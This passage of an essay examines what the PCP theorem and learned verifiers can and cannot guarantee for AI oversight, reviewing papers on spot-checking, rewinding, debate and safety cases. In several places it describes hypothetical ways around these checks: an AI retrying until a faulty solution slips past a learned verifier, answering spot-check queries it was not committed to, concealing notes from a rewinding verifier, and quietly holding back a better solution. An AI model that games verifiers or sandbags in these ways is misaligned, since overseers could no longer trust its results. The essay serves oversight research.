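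Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, assume that one verifier in a set of candidates always agrees with an expert. The learner sees solutions in which the expert has marked the first faulty step. With a million candidates, 337 such solutions are enough to choose, with 95% confidence, a verifier that is wrong on at most 5% of new solutions from the same source.

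This guarantee does not hold over repeated attempts. An AI that learns which step failed can rewrite that step and try again. If a verifier passes 5% of faulty solutions and attempts are independent, an AI that produces only faulty solutions has about a 50% chance of getting at least one accepted in 14 attempts, and a 95% chance in 59. A PCP's soundness error limits the chance of accepting a false claim whatever the prover writes, and repeating the check with new random bits makes that limit as small as we like. Running a learned verifier again on the same text may repeat the same mistake.

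Balcan and colleagues therefore also study verifiers that, for most problems, accept no faulty solution. A few hundred examples can again be enough if experts supply every acceptable solution to each practice problem. If they supply only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples needed can grow roughly in proportion to the number of candidates, so a million candidates could require about a million examples.

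A follow-up paper, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), lets the AI adapt to the verifier from the start. It counts accepted errors separately from rejected correct steps, because rejecting a correct step often just means the AI has to try again. In some cases, letting the verifier accept one more error during training can eliminate any number of wrong rejections. The paper also shows that such a verifier can turn an AI that only occasionally finds the right next step into one that usually produces a correct solution. The verifier reads everything up to the step it is judging, so it could catch the change in the meaning of "patients", but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

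*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies when to use a better check. A verifier that uses few resources scores each answer, and one that uses more, such as a human expert, settles doubtful cases. Suppose each score is the true probability that the answer is correct, and a mistake is as bad as having to make ten expert checks. The best policy is then to accept answers with scores above 0.9, reject those below 0.1 and send the rest to the expert.

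In practice the weaker verifier's scores may be badly wrong, so Kiyani and colleagues also give a method that makes no assumptions about that verifier. It sends a small random share of the confident cases to the expert and adjusts the two thresholds according to the results. In the long run, this keeps the share of wrong answers that it accepts close to a chosen target, where a wrong answer is one the expert would reject. The guarantee covers the whole stream of answers, so any particular accepted answer may still be wrong.

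### What a random sample establishes

Random checks of ordinary outputs can put a limit on their average error rate. If 59 independently drawn items contain no errors, the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 5% or more, 59 error-free draws would occur less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 error-free items. Like the number of queries in a PCP, these sample sizes do not grow with the size of the collection.

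Checking a sample is a sensible way to review 10,000 product descriptions translated by an AI, if a mistake in one does no harm to the others. The sample has to be random, and the AI must not be able to predict which items someone will check. The checker also has to recognise errors. If checkers notice only 30% of errors, finding none in 59 items shows only that the error rate is below about 17%.

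When a conclusion depends on every step, a single bad step could make it false. Suppose a reader checks 59 random steps of the 200-step argument and finds nothing wrong. A single bad step would escape such a check about 70% of the time, and the result does not even rule out eight bad steps with 95% confidence.

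## How to judge arguments about AI that cite the theorem

Some arguments about AI apply the PCP theorem's guarantee to cases it does not cover. A reader can test such an argument by identifying the formal claim, the string that serves as the proof, the moment when the AI commits to that string, and the conclusion drawn from the verifier's acceptance. In most mistaken arguments, one of the first three is missing or the conclusion claims more than the truth of the formal claim.

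*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) applies the theorem to AI safety unusually directly. Carlson proposes describing an AI's behaviour control system as axioms and rules, treating each behaviour as a theorem, and asking the AI for a PCP of that theorem. Carlson makes several of the mistakes below but also concedes the main difficulty.

### What the verifier reads

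The PCP theorem gives a way to rewrite any formal proof in a special format so that a few bits are enough to check it. Quanta Magazine extends the result from restaurant bills to "any computation, or even any mathematical proof", which is correct for proofs in a formal language. Madhu Sudan goes further in *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* and raises the possibility of quick checks on evidence "in all walks of life". But the theorem doesn't let us check a contract or a medical report this way, because such a document usually contains no formal claim and nobody has written it in the special format.

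A verifier that makes a constant number of queries still does more work as the claim grows, because it has to read the whole claim. Carlson has a verifier check a derivation in "PTIME or O(1) time", but reading the claim alone takes more than O(1) time.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier whose queries fell far more than its running time. Their test computation runs an image classifier on as many as 67 million random partial views of a handwritten digit, then takes a majority vote. With a prover's help, the verifier called the classifier only about 76 times. Yet verifying the largest computation still took 12% as long as running it directly, and for computations with fewer than about seven million classifier calls, verifying took longer than a direct run. These times leave out a one-time step in which the verifier reads a description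 of the whole computation. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

### When the AI commits to its proof

If a user asks an AI to justify ten randomly chosen steps of an argument that the AI has never written out, the exchange resembles a PCP with ten queries, but the AI can invent each step after hearing the question. Kalai (2023) told a class at MIT that if the prover knew the locations, "he will cheat". For the earlier eight-clause formula, a prover that hears the chosen clause before writing its proof can pass every time.

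The guarantee holds again if something fixes the answers in advance. A written proof does this, and in practice so does a hash of the proof. Guan and colleagues propose another method for an AI that runs on a machine the verifier controls. The AI computes its long proof without sending it, and the verifier saves a snapshot of the AI's state. The verifier then asks for one position in the proof, and restores the snapshot before asking for each further position. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the answers behave like entries in a fixed table. The method fails if the AI can keep notes anywhere the verifier does not reset, as an agent with internet access probably could.

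### Which claims have proofs, and who finds them

Being able to check a proof by reading three bits does not reduce the number of candidates an AI would have to search through to find one. Even if the AI could discard bad candidates quickly, a 1,000-bit witness has 2^1,000 possible values. The PCP does not help find the witness either, because an honest prover computes the PCP from a witness it already has.

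The theorem even removes the shortcut of finding a proof that passes most checks and then improving it. By the argument used earlier for Max-3SAT, an algorithm that could quickly write such a proof for every true claim would show that P equals NP.

Another mistake is to extend the theorem to claims that have no short proof. Carlson suggests that the prover's power could include settling "currently undecidable theorems", and calls theorem-proving NP-complete. Theorem-proving is NP-complete only if the question includes a limit on the proof's length. The PCP theorem's guarantee holds against a prover of any power, but it only protects the verifier from false proofs and does not create short proofs where none exist.

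Many safety claims have the form "No input makes this network do something dangerous." Such a claim has no obvious short witness, though a single dangerous input would be a short witness for its negation. Interactive proofs can handle many claims of this form, but the honest prover may need exponential time.

Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, describes a conjecture by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about such claims. It concerns a neural network that turns 2n bits into n numbers, where either the weights are random or every input gives at least one positive number. A single input with only negative outputs rules out the second case. Christiano conjectures that the second case also has a short witness that distinguishes it from the random case with 99% confidence. Aaronson is sceptical, because a network might have the property for some inscrutable reason. If Christiano is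 right, an AI could put such a witness into PCP format.

### What acceptance establishes

Suppose an AI submits a valid proof that a program never writes outside its own folder. The proof passes every check whether the AI is honest or scheming, so acceptance is no evidence about the AI's honesty or aims. The claim that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on may sound similar to the claim that acceptance shows honesty, but theirs is true, because people can validate a proof whatever the goals of the AI that wrote it.

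Carlson tries to make ethics checkable by assigning a prime number to each part of a robot's decision tree. The part labelled "Is task ethical?" has the number 31. Each path through the tree is assigned the product of the numbers along it, so anyone can confirm that the path 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558 includes the ethical test by dividing by 31. But this shows only that the path includes a test with that label, and the test could give terrible answers. Carlson admits that nobody can yet describe ethical axioms precisely in general. Without precise axioms, there is no formal claim to which the theorem could apply.

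A person who checks three bits does not learn why a claim is true. Kalai points out that one could write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that reading three bits gives some confidence in it. The reader might see 0, 1 and 1, and would learn no number theory from them. In a zero-knowledge PCP, the prover hides everything except the truth of the claim.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an AI that uses confidential medical records to assess whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to trust the conclusion without seeing the records. The paper proves that no method can hide the data in every case where correctness depends on a black box, such as a physician's judgement. Hiding the data becomes possible if the physician cryptographically signs each answer, given a standard assumption about hash functions. The employer would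 then have good reason to believe the conclusion but could not explain it.

### What the error probability means

A PCP's error probability describes the verifier's coin tosses, and the mathematical claim being checked is true or false regardless of how they land. *The Death of Proof* (Horgan, 1993) confuses the two when it describes a new kind of computational proof as offering "only the probability—not the certainty—of truth". Under the standard definition, a correct proof of a true claim passes every check. Quanta Magazine's account mistakenly says that a correct proof passes most checks but not all of them because it is "still just probabilistic".

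A soundness error of 1/2 means that a check accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, not that half of the accepted claims are false. Suppose an AI submits 900 true claims, each with a correct proof, and 100 false ones, each of which passes a check half the time. One check per claim accepts all 900 true claims and about 50 false ones, so about 5.3% of the accepted claims are false. If each claim must pass seven checks, each using new random bits, a false claim gets through with probability 1/128, and the share falls to about 0.09%.

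The result depends heavily on what the AI submits. The table gives the share of accepted claims that are false.

| False claims among those submitted | After 1 check | After 7 checks | After 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.09% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.8% | 0.0001% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 89% | 0.1% |

The bottom row might describe an AI that submits thousands of guesses and has a proof for very few of them. Seven checks bring the soundness error below 1%, but nearly nine in ten of the claims accepted are still false. Thirteen more checks solve this problem. This is a good reason to choose a much smaller error than seems necessary.

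Carlson correctly warns that an error of 2^−100 is not the chance that an accepted behaviour is unsafe, but then suggests that a company could sell "safe AGI" with a failure rate of 2^−100. Some of the paper's tests draw behaviours at random. If one behaviour in a billion is dangerous, a million draws have about a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous one, no matter how small the error of each test is.

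### Hardness of approximation and oversight

The theorem's best-known consequence is that, if P ≠ NP, fast algorithms can't find even good approximate solutions to many problems. This doesn't show that a weak overseer can't judge a strong AI, because it concerns finding a solution from the problem alone, in the worst case. An overseer receives a solution from the AI and can ask for a certificate with it. Anyone can count how many clauses an assignment satisfies in one pass through the formula, however hard the assignment was to find.

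The hardness results limit what an overseer can learn without a certificate. Suppose an AI returns an assignment that satisfies 88% of the clauses of a 3-SAT formula and says it could do no better. The overseer can confirm the 88%. But Håstad's theorem makes it NP-hard to tell formulas where at most 88% of the clauses can be satisfied from formulas where all of them can, so an AI that held back a perfect solution could escape notice. If the AI claims to have satisfied every clause, it has to show the assignment, and the overseer can check it.

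### The theorem as a guide to oversight research

The theorem does matter for oversight, because it proves that a weak checker can in principle check a far stronger prover's formal claims. Aaronson recalls that when OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022, it was most excited about whether the PCP theorem and related results could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful AI to tell the truth. The obvious difficulty, in his view, is that these theorems need a formal statement, and formalising "this AI will be nice" may be "90% of the problem". He still hopes something will come of the idea.

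In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found a case where spot checks work with a single AI, even though some steps need human judgement. Debate needs one of two AIs to be truthful, but their method instead needs the task to be robust, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgements change. In the later version by Guan and colleagues, the AI commits to a list of all the judgements and proves that its result follows from them. Because the task is robust, a wrong result means that more than a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong, whereas a PCP has to encode the proof to guarantee that a false claim produces many errors. With ε = 5%, checking 90 random judgements finds an error with 99% probability.

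Few tasks are robust as they stand, so Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps little with one of their examples, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose 25 people judge each of 400 passages, and all 25 agree on each one. Changing 13 of the 10,000 answers is enough to make a bad passage look good, so ε is about 0.1%. A verifier would need to check about 2,300 random answers to have a 95% chance of finding a false one, while asking one person about every passage takes only 400 answers.

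Even a sound protocol is only one part of a case that an AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough, and requires the developer to defend further claims about how training went. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate as a safety method, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that nobody can yet prove such oversight would work for a superintelligent AI, even in a toy setting.

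Other researchers doubt that checking is generally easier than doing. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth argues that if he investigated almost any product in his house, he would find flaws he had missed when buying it and would have paid to avoid. He expects people to miss similar flaws in alignment research they delegate to AI. Christiano, as Wentworth understands him, thinks verification is usually easy enough for delegation to work. Some readers were closer to Christiano's view. They replied that people gain enormously from relying on each other's work, and that a sensible overseer would delegate the tasks whose results are easiest to check.

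In the discussion, Wentworth wrote that "Most real-world problems are outside of NP". His example was choosing a fridge, since he could not write a circuit that decides which one best serves his long-term values. Another commenter objected that some formal problems, such as counting a formula's satisfying assignments, are probably outside NP, but that choosing a fridge is not a formal problem. The objection is right, so the PCP theorem cannot settle the dispute for either side. Finding out how often people notice flaws in informal work takes experiments, like the one with the BMJ's reviewers.
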